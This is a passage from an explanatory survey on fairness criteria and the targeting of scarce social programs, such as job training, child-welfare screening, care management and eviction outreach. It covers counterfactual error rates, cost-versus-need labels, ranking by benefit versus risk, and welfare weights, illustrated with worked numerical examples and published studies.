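| Type | Group A | Group B | Share the judge detains, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous: new crime either way | 150 | 100 | 80% |
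| Preventable: new crime only if released | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Backlash: new crime only if detained | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Safe: no new crime either way | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge treats people of the same type alike, so the decisions satisfy principal fairness. But an auditor with ordinary records would find that, among people who went on to commit a new crime, the judge had detained 60% of those in group A and 50% of those in group B, which violates equalized odds. The gap arises because more of group A's offenders are of the dangerous type, whom the judge detains most often.

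Imai and Jiang show that principal fairness guarantees equalized odds, statistical parity and equal predictive values if all groups contain the same mix of types. They don't expect this condition to hold often, since discrimination affects schooling, income and many other things that influence how people respond to a decision.

Principal fairness has the same missing-label problem as Kallus and Zhou's rates, and Imai and Jiang address it with the same kind of assumption. If training harms nobody, the share of clients who would find a job either way is the employment rate without the course, the share who would find none either way is the unemployment rate with it, and the rest are responders. If the records also include everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes, an auditor can work out how often each type got a place. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human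 Decision-Making* (2020) applies this idea to a pretrial risk score. Within each type, it measures the largest difference between groups in judges' decisions, when judges see the score and when they don't. A smaller difference with the score means the score made the decisions fairer.

Principal fairness permits some rules that many people would call unfair. In an example from Imai and Jiang, a rule with a cutoff of 0.8 for one group and 0.4 for the other satisfies the criterion because it happens to select 36% of every type in both groups. Under this rule, two people who both score 0.6 would get different decisions because of their group. Imai and Jiang also acknowledge that infra-marginality, which made a single cutoff produce unequal error rates in the earlier pretrial example, affects their criterion too, so decisions can be fair among people with similar features and still appear unfair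 overall.

### Errors against the untreated outcome

Some agencies need to identify the people at highest risk rather than the responders. Staff at a child-abuse hotline, for example, have to find the children in most danger, so they need to know what would happen if nobody investigated. That involves only one potential outcome, Y(0), which is much easier to learn about because past cases without an investigation show it directly.

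Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) proposed defining error rates this way in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. If 1 now stands for the bad outcome, the true positive rate becomes P(flagged | Y(0) = 1) and the false positive rate becomes P(flagged | Y(0) = 0). Counterfactual equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups.

They explain the need for it with a school that offers tutoring to students who are likely to fail an exam. Anyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys go. As a numerical example, suppose that 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without help, that a model flags exactly those 80 students, and that 20 of the flagged boys get a tutor. Of the 80 boys who pass, the model had flagged 20, a false positive rate of 25%. The girls' rate is zero. The model made no mistakes about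 who needed a tutor, but an auditor who compared its flags with the exam results would still find it biased against boys.

Estimating the new rates requires some assumptions:

- Investigating one family does not affect the outcome for another.
- Every kind of case had some chance of going without an investigation.
- The records include everything that influenced both the decision and the untreated outcome.

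The last of these is untestable. Coston and colleagues then use a method called doubly robust estimation. They start with a model's prediction of the untreated outcome for each case. Where nobody investigated, they add a correction,

(actual outcome − prediction) / (chance that such a case goes without an investigation),

so that an untreated case of a kind that staff usually investigate counts for more. With enough data, the averages come out right if either the predictions or the chances are right, even if the other is wrong.

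They applied this to more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome was whether someone called about the family again within six months. One model was trained on all past calls, whether or not staff had investigated them. The other was trained only on calls that staff had not investigated, to predict what would happen without an investigation. The first model looked better when judged against recorded outcomes, but the second was better at predicting outcomes without an investigation. The first underestimated the risk in families whom an investigation had helped.

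Later decisions by social workers supported the same conclusion. The county investigates about half of all calls. At that rate, the first model would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which social workers removed the child from home, while the second would have caught 73% of them. In Coston and colleagues' test, the first model's scores predicted removal slightly worse than chance. This check relies on social workers' judgment of risk, so it isn't fully independent, but it doesn't use the statistical method in question.

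The choice of label also affected the comparison by race. The second model seemed poorly calibrated across races when measured against recorded outcomes, but it was well calibrated for both black and white families when measured against the untreated outcome. Staff had investigated black families more often, which lowered their recorded risk.

Equalizing the recorded error rates can create a real gap. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups with identical untreated risk. An intervention cut the risk by 90% in both groups, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. A standard method then adjusted the scores to equalize the recorded rates. The rates below are calculated from average scores, without a cutoff, so a false negative rate of 50% means people who would have had the bad outcome got an average score of 0.5.

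| Errors against the untreated outcome | Often treated group | Less often treated group |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate before the adjustment | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate after it | 58% | 64% |
| False positive rate before the adjustment | 33% | 33% |
| False positive rate after it | 30% | 34% |

The adjustment made the scores worse at finding people at risk in both groups, and more so in the group that had already received less help. Coston and colleagues also prove that equalized odds on recorded outcomes carries over to untreated outcomes only if a set of terms involving past treatment and its effects balances exactly. The terms balance if, among other conditions, the groups have equal base rates and past decisions favored neither group. Coston and colleagues see little reason to expect this in practice. But their evidence that the adjustment does harm comes from simulated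 data, because error rates in the Allegheny data were already balanced by race.

Counterfactual equalized odds is easy to confuse with criteria based on how a decision would have differed if the person had been of another race or sex. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that such criteria are wrong for a child welfare hotline, whose staff must act on the danger a child is actually in. Coston and colleagues make the same point with the example of a girl who is likely to fail because her parents and teachers neglected her education. She needs a tutor, even though she might not have needed one had she been a boy.

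Imai and Jiang object that the untreated outcome describes a person's risk but not how the decision would change it. In their example, a judge detains 66% of the people in group A who would offend if released and 62% of those in group B, which violates counterfactual equalized odds. That criterion groups "preventable" cases, people who would offend only if released, with "dangerous" ones, who would offend even if detained. Imai and Jiang's own criterion separates them. The two criteria coincide if everyone would have the same outcome under detention, as they would if nobody could commit a crime in jail.

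Job training is far from that situation. In the opening section's example, an office that trains only the welders and an office that trains only the carers each reach 70 of the 180 clients who would be out of work without the course. Both have a true positive rate of 39% against the untreated outcome, but the office that trains the welders produces six times as many additional jobs.

### Parity in the training data and after deployment

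Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that error rates that are equal before a tool goes into use may not stay equal afterward, even if the people and the tool stay the same. This is because the tool is meant to change decisions, the decisions change outcomes, and the error rates are calculated from those outcomes.

Suppose the model in the school example is now imperfect, but its error rates are the same for boys and girls before the school offers any tutoring. The school then tutors every student the model flags. Among the tutored students who would otherwise have failed, all the boys pass but only half the girls do.

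| Per 100 students | Boys and girls, before tutoring | Boys, after | Girls, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Would pass without a tutor but flagged | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Actually fail | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| True positive rate on recorded outcomes | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| False positive rate on recorded outcomes | 20% | 47% | 36% |

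The boys' true positive rate falls to zero because the tutoring worked for every boy the model flagged. The school let down the girls, but an auditor looking only at the new figures might conclude that the model had stopped working for boys. Measured against the untreated outcome, the rates are still 75% and 20% for both boys and girls.

Mishler and Dalmasso ran a similar test on simulated loans that made applicants more likely to buy a home. Their predictor was random noise, so its error rates were equal across groups at first. Lenders then approved more of the applicants in one group who had positive predictions. Both error rates fell in that group and did not change in the other, and the gap grew as lenders relied more on the predictor. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how large the effect would be for a tool in use.

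The claim is that error-rate parity at training may fail later. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, describe the result more strongly, as proof that parity at training makes a later violation necessary. That goes too far, because the rates could change by the same amount in both groups, or a tool could have no influence on decisions. But nothing in the training data guarantees that the rates will change together.

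Statistical parity still holds after deployment because it does not involve outcomes, and Zezulka and Genin report that some researchers recommend it for that reason. This is a weak reason, because statistical parity would also still hold if the program stopped helping anyone. Counterfactual equalized odds also holds after deployment, as long as the population and its response to treatment stay the same. But Zezulka and Genin object that it does not test whether the policy reduces or increases inequality in the outcome itself.

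Despite these problems, most tools in use still predict recorded outcomes without accounting for past decisions, according to Liu and colleagues in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. They note that such models are fragile when programs change. A risk score trained on data from years with little pretrial support will overestimate risk once courts begin to offer it.

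### Cost in place of need

The label can also be wrong in a simpler way, by measuring something other than what the program is for. Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Because the programs are expensive, health systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

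The software relies on two substitutions. Health systems want to enroll the patients who would benefit most, and identifying them requires estimating the program's effect. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest health needs, which turns the task into prediction. The software then predicts how much each patient's care will cost and uses that as a measure of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the program, and doctors considered those above the 55th for it. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would raise the share of black patients among those who get additional help from 17.7% to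 46.5%.

This happened because the software was trained to predict cost. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. In the whole sample, they had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. They went to the emergency room more often and to outpatient appointments less often. The software therefore underestimated how sick they were, even though it predicted cost well.

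An error-rate audit that used cost as the outcome would have checked the software against the same flawed label. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which most outside auditors lack. They reported the bias to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on national data from more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers and the manufacturer then built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

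Hospitals have a practical reason to use cost as the label, since they collect much of their data for billing, as Liu and colleagues point out. Employment offices and housing agencies also work mostly with administrative records. Replacing cost with health fixed only the second of the two substitutions, because the new score still ranks patients by how sick they are rather than by how much the program would help them. The program may do less for the sickest patients than for others whose illnesses a nurse can help control. To find out, a health system would have to estimate what the program does for different kinds of patient.

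## Choosing recipients by expected benefit under a budget

Suppose an employment office has estimated how much its course helps each kind of client, and it has fewer places than clients. To get as many additional people into work as possible, it should rank clients by expected benefit and offer places from the top of the list until none are left.

### The cutoff on benefit

The expected benefit to people with features x is τ(x). The office picks a rule D(x), which equals 1 for the people it serves and 0 for everyone else. It wants to maximize the average of τ(x)D(x) while serving at most a share b of its clients.

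The proof works by swapping recipients. If the office has given a place to a client with an expected benefit of 0.1 and turned away one with 0.4, moving the place adds 0.3 jobs on average at no extra cost. The office can keep swapping until nobody it turns away has a higher expected benefit than anyone it serves, which amounts to a cutoff on expected benefit. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, use the same argument for choosing among whole groups, such as schools or counties.

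When the number of places is fixed, that number determines the cutoff. An office that can buy more places also has to ask whether each one is worth its price. If a job is worth v dollars and a place costs c dollars, serving a client gains vτ(x) − c on average, which is positive when

τ(x) > c / v.

If the course costs $5,000 and a job is worth $20,000, the office should train everyone whose expected benefit is above 0.25. The lender's cutoff is also a ratio of losses to gains, but it applies to the chance of an outcome rather than to a change in that chance. The lender can also calculate its gains and losses from its own accounts, while the office has to decide what a job is worth to the client and to everyone else. If some places cost more than others, for example because a client needs childcare to attend, the office should rank clients by expected benefit per dollar.

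Park (2026), in *Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium*, also subtracts a fixed cost for each recipient, and traces this line of work to a 2004 paper by Charles Manski. Park notes that most of this work assumes that one person's treatment affects nobody else. Job training can violate this assumption, because a trained client may take a vacancy that another client would have filled. The individual benefits then add up to more jobs than the program creates.

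Park's example is discount coupons, which raise demand and therefore the price that people without coupons pay. A planner who accounts for this has to compare whole allocations instead of ranking groups one at a time, and with 30 groups there are more than a billion allocations. Park proves that, under fairly broad conditions, a coupon for one group does more good when other groups have coupons too, and that this makes the best allocation quick to compute.

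### Sixty places for two groups

The following example uses invented figures and ignores such spillovers. An office has 60 training places and 200 clients, 100 in each of two groups. The course harms nobody, so the expected benefit is the share of responders.

| Kind of client | Number | Baseline risk | Expected benefit | Expected responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high benefit | 40 | 70% | 0.5 | 20 |
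| Group A, no benefit | 60 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, high benefit | 20 | 60% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Group B, low benefit | 80 | 90% | 0.125 | 10 |

Each group has 20 expected responders, so the average benefit is 0.2 in both. The next table compares three ways of filling the places.

| | Highest benefit first | Equal true positive rates | Highest risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places for group A | 40 | 24 | 0 |
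| Places for group B | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| Additional jobs in group A | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Additional jobs in group B | 10 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Additional jobs in total | 30 | 24 | 7.5 |
| True positive rate, group A | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| True positive rate, group B | 50% | 60% | 37.5% |

Ranking by benefit produces the most jobs, but it reaches all of group A's responders and only half of group B's, even though the course does equal good in the two groups on average. In group A, the office can use its records to identify a set of 40 people that contains every responder. In group B, ten of the responders are scattered among 80 people whom the office cannot tell apart, and only one in eight of the 80 would gain from a place. The office applies the same cutoff to everyone, so the gap comes from how benefit is distributed within each group, as with infra-marginality in the pretrial example.

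The middle column shows the best the office can do if it must reach the same share of responders in each group. With 40 places, 20 in each group, it can reach half the responders in both. To raise both shares further, it has to give four places to group B's low-benefit clients for every place it gives to group A, so the last 20 places produce only four jobs. If the office ranked clients by benefit, it would give those 20 places to group A and produce ten jobs.

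Parity results in six fewer jobs here, but the gap is still worth investigating. If a few extra questions at intake could identify the responders in all three sets, including the ten among group B's 80 low-benefit clients, the office could give all 40 responders a place and have 20 places left over. It would then create 40 jobs and also satisfy parity.

Group B is much worse off, since only 16 of its members would find a job without the course, compared with 66 in group A. Ranking by risk gives group B all 60 places, but the group gains fewer jobs from them than from the 20 places it gets under the benefit rule. The 20 clients in group B whom the course helps most have a lower baseline risk than the other 80, so the office passes them over and gives every place to clients for whom a place produces only an eighth of a job. Even an office that cared only about group B should rank by benefit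 within the group, which would gain the group 15 jobs from the same 60 places.

A lottery would produce 12 jobs on average, also more than the risk rule. But the example is extreme. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reports that targeting on risk tends to do better than choosing at random.

### When risk is a good guide to benefit

For a program that harms nobody, expected benefit is the product of two quantities:

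expected benefit = baseline risk × share of the people at risk whom the program helps.

Ranking people by baseline risk ignores the share of at-risk people the program helps. In the example, the course helps 71% of at-risk people in group A's high-benefit set and 83% in group B's, but only 14% in group B's low-benefit set. Ranking by risk and ranking by expected benefit agree if the program helps the same share of at-risk people everywhere, or a larger share where risk is higher.

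*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu and colleagues) uses an umbrella and a drug to illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and estimating an intervention's effect. An umbrella works for anyone caught in the rain, so a person deciding whether to carry one only needs a forecast. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know whether this patient will do better with it than without it. Some social programs resemble the umbrella. In Los Angeles County, researchers predict who will become homeless so that the county can offer them cash. Prediction is enough if the payment works so well that differences in its effect from person to person hardly matter.

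In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release means electronic monitoring before trial. For a time, the county recommended it for defendants with a high predicted risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Liu and colleagues estimated how much supervision reduced missed court dates. The reduction was somewhat larger for riskier defendants, so the county's approach had some basis. But the average reduction was also larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for black and Hispanic defendants. A single risk cutoff therefore prevented fewer missed court dates than the county could have prevented by choosing the same number of people differently.

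This doesn't show that the county should have supervised more white defendants. Liu and colleagues say their analysis can't support a policy recommendation, and monitoring burdens the person who wears the device. They also argue that officials who think riskier people deserve more scrutiny should defend that scrutiny on moral grounds rather than assume it is efficient.

Better risk prediction doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues note that the model in the American reemployment program from the opening section predicted claim length better than earlier models from other states, but its predictions were still a poor guide to benefit.

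There are still moral reasons to rank by risk. People who will be out of work longest are often the worst off, and many people think they have the strongest claim to help, even if others would gain more from it. Ranking by risk is also easier to explain to the public than ranking by estimated effects. Liu and colleagues accept these reasons but want agencies to state which goal they are pursuing, because existing procedures often reflect objectives that nobody has openly discussed.

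In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a charity's cash transfer program in Kenya, using machine learning to predict how poor each household was and how much the money would help it. They concluded that choosing households by poverty alone was unattractive under standard measures of social welfare unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive. *Comparing Targeting Strategies* similarly finds that targeting on benefit produces better outcomes even for a policymaker with egalitarian preferences, unless those preferences strongly favor high-risk people regardless of benefit.

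### How precisely an office must know the benefit

Risk is easier to estimate than expected benefit. Suppose a trial gives the course to 100 clients of one kind and withholds it from 100 similar clients. Fifty of the trained clients find a job, compared with 40 of the untrained. The office can then estimate that these clients' risk of not finding a job without the course is 60%, give or take 10 percentage points, and that the course lowers this risk by 10 points, give or take 14. The second margin is larger than the estimated benefit, so the office can't rule out that the course does nothing.

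The office can also often estimate risk from its existing records of past clients who got no help. To estimate benefit, it needs either a trial or records that include everything that influenced who got a place. Liu and colleagues add that effects in social programs are often close to zero and hard to distinguish from noise, and that differences in an effect between kinds of people are harder to detect than the effect itself.

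These difficulties qualify the case for targeting on benefit. *Comparing Targeting Strategies* reports an advantage for this approach, but from an analysis that simulated a more accurate estimate of benefit. The paper cites the difficulty of estimating benefit as one reason agencies still target on risk.

Casacuberta and Hardt argue that the difficulty matters less than it seems, because choosing recipients doesn't require precise estimates. In the two-group example, the office would fill the places in the same way and create the same 30 jobs even if every estimate were off by 0.15 in either direction. The high-benefit clients would still score at least 0.35 and everyone else at most 0.275.

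In the general argument, the population has M groups with effects between 0 and 1. If a group's effect is far from the cutoff, a rough estimate is enough to put it on the correct side. If the effect is close to the cutoff, a mistake loses little benefit, because the office replaces one group with another that gains almost as much. Estimating every effect to within ε takes a number of observations proportional to M/ε², but getting within a share ε of the best possible total benefit usually takes a number proportional to M/ε. With ten groups and ε = 0.04, that is 250 observations instead of 6,250, ignoring constant factors.

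The saving depends on how the effects are distributed. The office needs more data if many groups have effects near the cutoff that are close enough to confuse but different enough for mistakes to add up. Casacuberta and Hardt suggest that the office could instead spend slightly more or less than planned, to move the cutoff to where fewer groups are near it.

They tested the idea on five randomized trials in education, economic development, labor economics and health care. They treated the estimates from each full trial as the truth, then checked how well they could choose groups using only a small part of the data. They found nearly optimal choices with even fewer observations than their theory predicted. This test probably makes the task look easier than it is, because the full trials' estimates also contain noise, which tends to make groups look more different than they are.

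Small effects also make it hard to rank recipients by expected benefit. The French counseling program raised employment by 2.3 percentage points on average, so its effects on different kinds of client probably differ by only a few points, and estimates from a small trial would be too rough to rank them by.

### Choosing neighborhoods or individuals

An agency can also avoid individual predictions by choosing whole schools or neighborhoods. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares the two approaches in a model where predictions cost money. In the simplest version, everyone gains the same amount from help, except that people already doing well gain less or nothing.

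Suppose a school system can afford to help a quarter of its students, and 40% of students are already doing well. If it helps everyone in the neediest quarter of its schools, it wastes money on students who don't need help. If it buys a perfect prediction for each student, it avoids this waste but has less money left to help students. It should therefore buy the predictions only if they cost a smaller share of the budget than the share of students in the neediest schools who are doing well.

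That share depends on how unequal the schools are. If the proportion of students doing well ranges evenly from 8% in the neediest school to 72% in the best, it averages 16% in the neediest quarter. If it ranges only from 32% to 48%, it averages 34%. The predictions are thus worth buying at up to 16% of the budget in the unequal system and up to 34% in the more equal one. In general, with schools spread evenly around an average proportion r, from r(1 − g) to r(1 + g), choosing schools is at least as good when

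price of prediction / budget ≥ r × (1 − g × (1 − share of students the budget covers)).

Predictions are harder to justify when inequality is greater, meaning g is larger, or when the budget is smaller. Shirali and colleagues prove similar results for cases where the gain shrinks gradually as people become better off, and where school staff can steer help away from most of the students who are doing best.

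They illustrate the model with American school districts, using household income as a stand-in for students' welfare and assuming that predictions cost 20% of the budget. Choosing districts did better than choosing individual students in New York and around Los Angeles, but worse in Utah. Inequality among the New York districts was almost twice as high as among the Los Angeles ones and four times as high as among Utah's.

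Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, extended the model to agencies that have to pay for data on each person. They also found that choosing groups is more efficient than choosing individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive and inequality is high, as well as when individual welfare is hard to predict. Because receiving aid for the poor reveals that a person is poor, they examined whether adding a formal privacy guarantee would change which approach was better, and found that it made little difference.

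Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, reached a different conclusion about St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. They studied door-to-door visits that tell tenants at risk of eviction where to get help. They had court records and risk scores for 26,770 residential properties in the city and the surrounding county, of which 8.5% counted as high risk. They compared visiting only the high-risk properties with visiting every property in the neighborhoods with the most evictions. Visits to another neighborhood cost more than visits next door.

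In one scenario, a visit cut the chance of eviction by 30%, and the budget was enough to visit every property in three neighborhoods. In St. Louis County, visiting only high-risk properties prevented an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 from visiting every property in the chosen neighborhoods. Targeting lost most of its advantage only in the county, and only when the budget was small, travel between neighborhoods cost 50 times as much as travel within them, and canvassers had to visit the riskiest properties first.

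Mashiat and colleagues give two main reasons for the disagreement. First, the cost of one more visit depends on how close the risky properties are to one another, and the model of Shirali and colleagues doesn't include such a cost. Second, risk in St. Louis is more scattered than the city's reputation suggests. By the calculation used for schools, if 90% of properties are at low risk, and the proportion ranges from 80% in the worst neighborhood to 100% in the best, then at least 80% of the visits in any neighborhood go to tenants who don't need them, so predictions would be worth buying even at a very high price. Mashiat and colleagues also note that the assumption that local staff can skip the people who are doing best fits schools better than canvassing, where someone without risk scores has to knock on every door.

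Two assumptions in the St. Louis calculation favor targeting. The first is that the budget pays for travel but not for making the predictions. The second is that a visit reduces every tenant's chance of eviction by the same percentage, so the tenants at highest risk benefit the most. If visits do little for tenants who are furthest behind on rent, the riskiest properties may not be the best ones to visit.

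### More places or better predictions

An agency with extra money can spend it on serving more people or on choosing recipients better. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied this choice using German administrative records of 553,980 unemployment spells among 274,515 jobseekers. The spells began between 2010 and 2015, and about 15% lasted more than a year, which is Germany's definition of long-term unemployment.

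A machine learning model was trained on unemployment spells from 2010 and 2011 to predict how long a person would be out of work, and tested on spells from 2015. It explained 15% of the variation in length, which is typical for predictions of this kind. An office that used the model to pick 10% of jobseekers would reach 28% of those who became long-term unemployed, and one that picked 25% would reach 56%. To reach three quarters of them, an office would have to serve about 40% of all jobseekers, although only 15% became long-term unemployed.

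Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two kinds of spending using the prediction-access ratio, which is the gain from a small increase in the share of people served divided by the gain from an equal increase in the share of variation the model explains. If the ratio is 3, one more percentage point of capacity does as much good as three more points of explained variation. The office should then add places as long as a point of capacity costs less than three times as much as a point of explained variation.

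In a simplified model where outcomes and errors follow bell curves, they prove that the ratio is at least 1 when predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation and a program serves no more people than the group it is trying to reach. Most programs operate under these conditions. The ratio becomes very large when there are very few places. Better prediction matters more at the extremes of accuracy. An office gains a lot from a first model if its predictions are nearly worthless, and it gains from removing the last errors if its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough places for everyone at risk.

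The German data showed roughly the same pattern. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also replaced their model with a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. With the tree, the share of high-risk jobseekers that an office would reach fell by only 1 to 8%. An office could make up for the loss by serving a few more people, and caseworkers could understand how the tree ranked their clients.

These results concern small improvements to a model that already predicts what the office cares about. In an AIhub interview, *The value of prediction in identifying the worst-off* (2025), Fischer-Abaigar explained that institutions rarely rebuild their systems and usually consider marginal improvements. The German study also measures value by the share of high-risk people the office reaches, not by how much it helps them. Changing what the office predicts can be worth far more than adding a few places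 or slightly improving the model, as the two-group example shows when the number of places varies.

| Places | Additional jobs, highest benefit first | Additional jobs, highest risk first | Additional jobs, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 60 | 30 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 80 | 32.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 120 | 37.5 | 30 | 24 |
| 140 | 40 | 40 | 28 |

An office needs 120 places to create 30 jobs if it ranks people by risk, but only 60 if it ranks them by benefit. At $5,000 a place, the extra 60 places cost $300,000. A trial that cost less than this and showed whom the course helps would pay for itself the first time the office used the results. With 140 places, both rankings reach everyone who could gain, so the choice between them no longer matters.

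The table also shows why the value of an extra place depends on the ranking. Under the benefit rule, every place after the 60th adds an eighth of a job. At $5,000 a place, each extra job costs $40,000, which is worth paying if a job is worth $50,000 but not if it is worth $20,000.

Collecting data also takes time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) models a planner who gathers observations on people before deciding whom to help. Predictions about each person become more accurate over time, but the ranking of people can get worse on average, and the planner can do less good than by acting earlier. The paper identifies inequality as one of the causes.

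*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues) applies actual prices to a simulated cash transfer program in Ethiopia, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households. A short survey to estimate whether a household is poor costs about $13, and the transfer is $100. Without a survey, the program has no individual information on the household. The paper first measures success by the number of households below the poverty line that receive money. Paying one more percent of households increased this number much more than surveying one more percent, but cost about eight times as much. For a typical program, which surveys 20% of households and pays 5%, the larger gain and the higher cost balanced out, so a growing program should expand surveys and payments together.

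They then used a standard formula from development economics that values a dollar more when it goes to a poorer household. With the setting they chose, a dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much as another. Under this formula, the same program was spending too little on surveys, and a new program should put much of its initial budget into them. The formula makes it valuable to distinguish very poor households from moderately poor ones, which the simple count had treated alike.

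With 20% of households surveyed, the program that did the most good made larger payments to fewer households when its budget was small, and switched abruptly to smaller payments to more households at larger budgets. When Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues let the planner adjust the surveys as well, this switch disappeared, and the best program raised the number of recipients and the size of the payment more smoothly as its budget grew.

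## Deciding whose benefit counts for more

Ranking clients by expected benefit produces the most jobs, but it counts every job equally, whoever gets it. If an office thinks a job matters more to some clients than to others, it needs a social welfare function that gives those clients' gains more weight.

### From the plain sum to the worst-off person

Suppose, in an invented example, that an office has one place on a course and two clients. The course would raise one client's income from $20,000 to $26,000 a year and the other's from $10,000 to $12,000. Income stands in for well-being, u.

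The utilitarian total favors the client on $20,000, who gains three times as much. An office that gives priority to the worse off first passes each person's well-being through a concave function g, which rises more slowly the better off the person already is:

W = g(u_1) + g(u_2) + … + g(u_n).

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed the most widely used version in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970):

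g(u) = u^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε), or g(u) = ln u when ε = 1.

The parameter ε is the planner's inequality aversion. At ε = 0, the formula is the plain sum. Above zero, if one person has half the well-being of another, a small gain to the first counts 2^ε times as much, which is twice as much at ε = 1 and four times at ε = 2. In the simulated Ethiopian program described earlier, ε was 3, so a dollar counted eight times as much for a household consuming half as much.

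The next table gives the increase in W from each choice, with incomes in thousands of dollars. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Inequality aversion | Train the client on $20,000 | Train the client on $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 6 | 2 |
| ε = 1 | 0.262 | 0.182 |
| ε = 2 | 0.0115 | 0.0167 |

The choice flips at an ε of about 1.5. Atkinson also suggested interpreting ε by finding the equal income for everyone that would be as good as the actual, unequal incomes. At ε = 2, incomes of $26,000 and $10,000 are as good as $14,400 each, while incomes of $20,000 and $12,000 are as good as $15,000 each. The planner therefore prefers the second pair, even though its average is $2,000 lower.

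Maximin, the Rawlsian rule that puts all the weight on the worst-off person, would give the place to the client on $10,000 even if the course raised that client's income by only one dollar. Atkinson's formula approaches maximin as ε grows.

When the outcome is simply having a job or not, every additional job moves one person from the lower level to the higher one, so it adds the same amount to W however concave g is. Priority for the worse off then changes the allocation only if the office also considers something else, such as income, health, or each client's chance of finding work. The table below applies Atkinson's formula to those chances in the earlier two-group example, which had 60 places.

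| Kind of client | Chance of a job without / with the course | Gain at ε = 0 | Gain at ε = 1 | Gain at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high benefit (40 people) | 30% / 80% | 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.08 |
| Group B, high benefit (20 people) | 40% / 90% | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| Group B, low benefit (80 people) | 10% / 22.5% | 0.125 | 0.81 | 5.56 |

At ε = 2 the office gives all 60 places to group B's low-benefit clients, as it would if it ranked by risk, and this produces 7.5 jobs instead of 30. An office can therefore defend ranking by risk on welfare grounds, but only if it cares about people's chances before the program as well as how they end up. Many people would find that hard to accept, because a client who is out of work at the end of the year is no better off for having started with a better chance.

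Maximin scores every allocation the same here, even one that leaves all the places empty, because 80 clients have a 10% chance and there are only 60 places, so at least 20 people stay at 10%. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, and then the next. It would also give all 60 places to group B's low-benefit clients.

### Claims for and against an outcome

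Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, offers a moral argument for giving priority to the worse off in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). In his account, a person has a claim in favor of one outcome over another if they are better off in it, and no claim either way if they are equally well off in both. The claim is stronger the more the person has at stake and the worse off they are. A fair choice responds to everyone's claims.

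In the two-income example, both clients have a claim to the place. The client on $20,000 has more at stake, but the client on $10,000 is worse off. If their stakes were equal, the poorer client would have the stronger claim, and this condition makes g concave. Adler's account doesn't specify how concave g should be, so it leaves ε open.

A welfare-based approach does rule out some allocations. In the two-group example, the office could equalize true positive rates by training 20 of group A's high-benefit clients and all 20 of group B's. This would reach half the responders in each group and leave 20 places empty. Twenty clients in group A would lose a place that would have helped them, and nobody in group B would gain anything. That allocation satisfies equal opportunity, but no client has a claim in favor of it.

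Under this account, group membership itself also adds no weight to a person's claim. A member of group B who is worse off has a stronger claim, but a well-off member has no stronger claim than an equally well-off member of group A.

Adler adds claims together, so enough weak claims can outweigh a strong one. Philosophers who compare people's complaints one pair at a time, such as T. M. Scanlon, are reluctant to add them up. They might object to giving eight people a one-in-eight chance each if that meant one person lost a near-certain chance of a job.

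### The weights that an allocation implies

A planner can start with welfare weights and work out the best allocation. Hu and Chen go the other way and ask which weights would make a given allocation the best one. Suppose first that the office can divide its resource finely, like hours of coaching. If moving an hour from one client to another would raise W, the allocation wasn't the best. At the best allocation, the last hour must therefore add the same amount to W wherever it goes:

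w_i × m_i = w_j × m_j = k,

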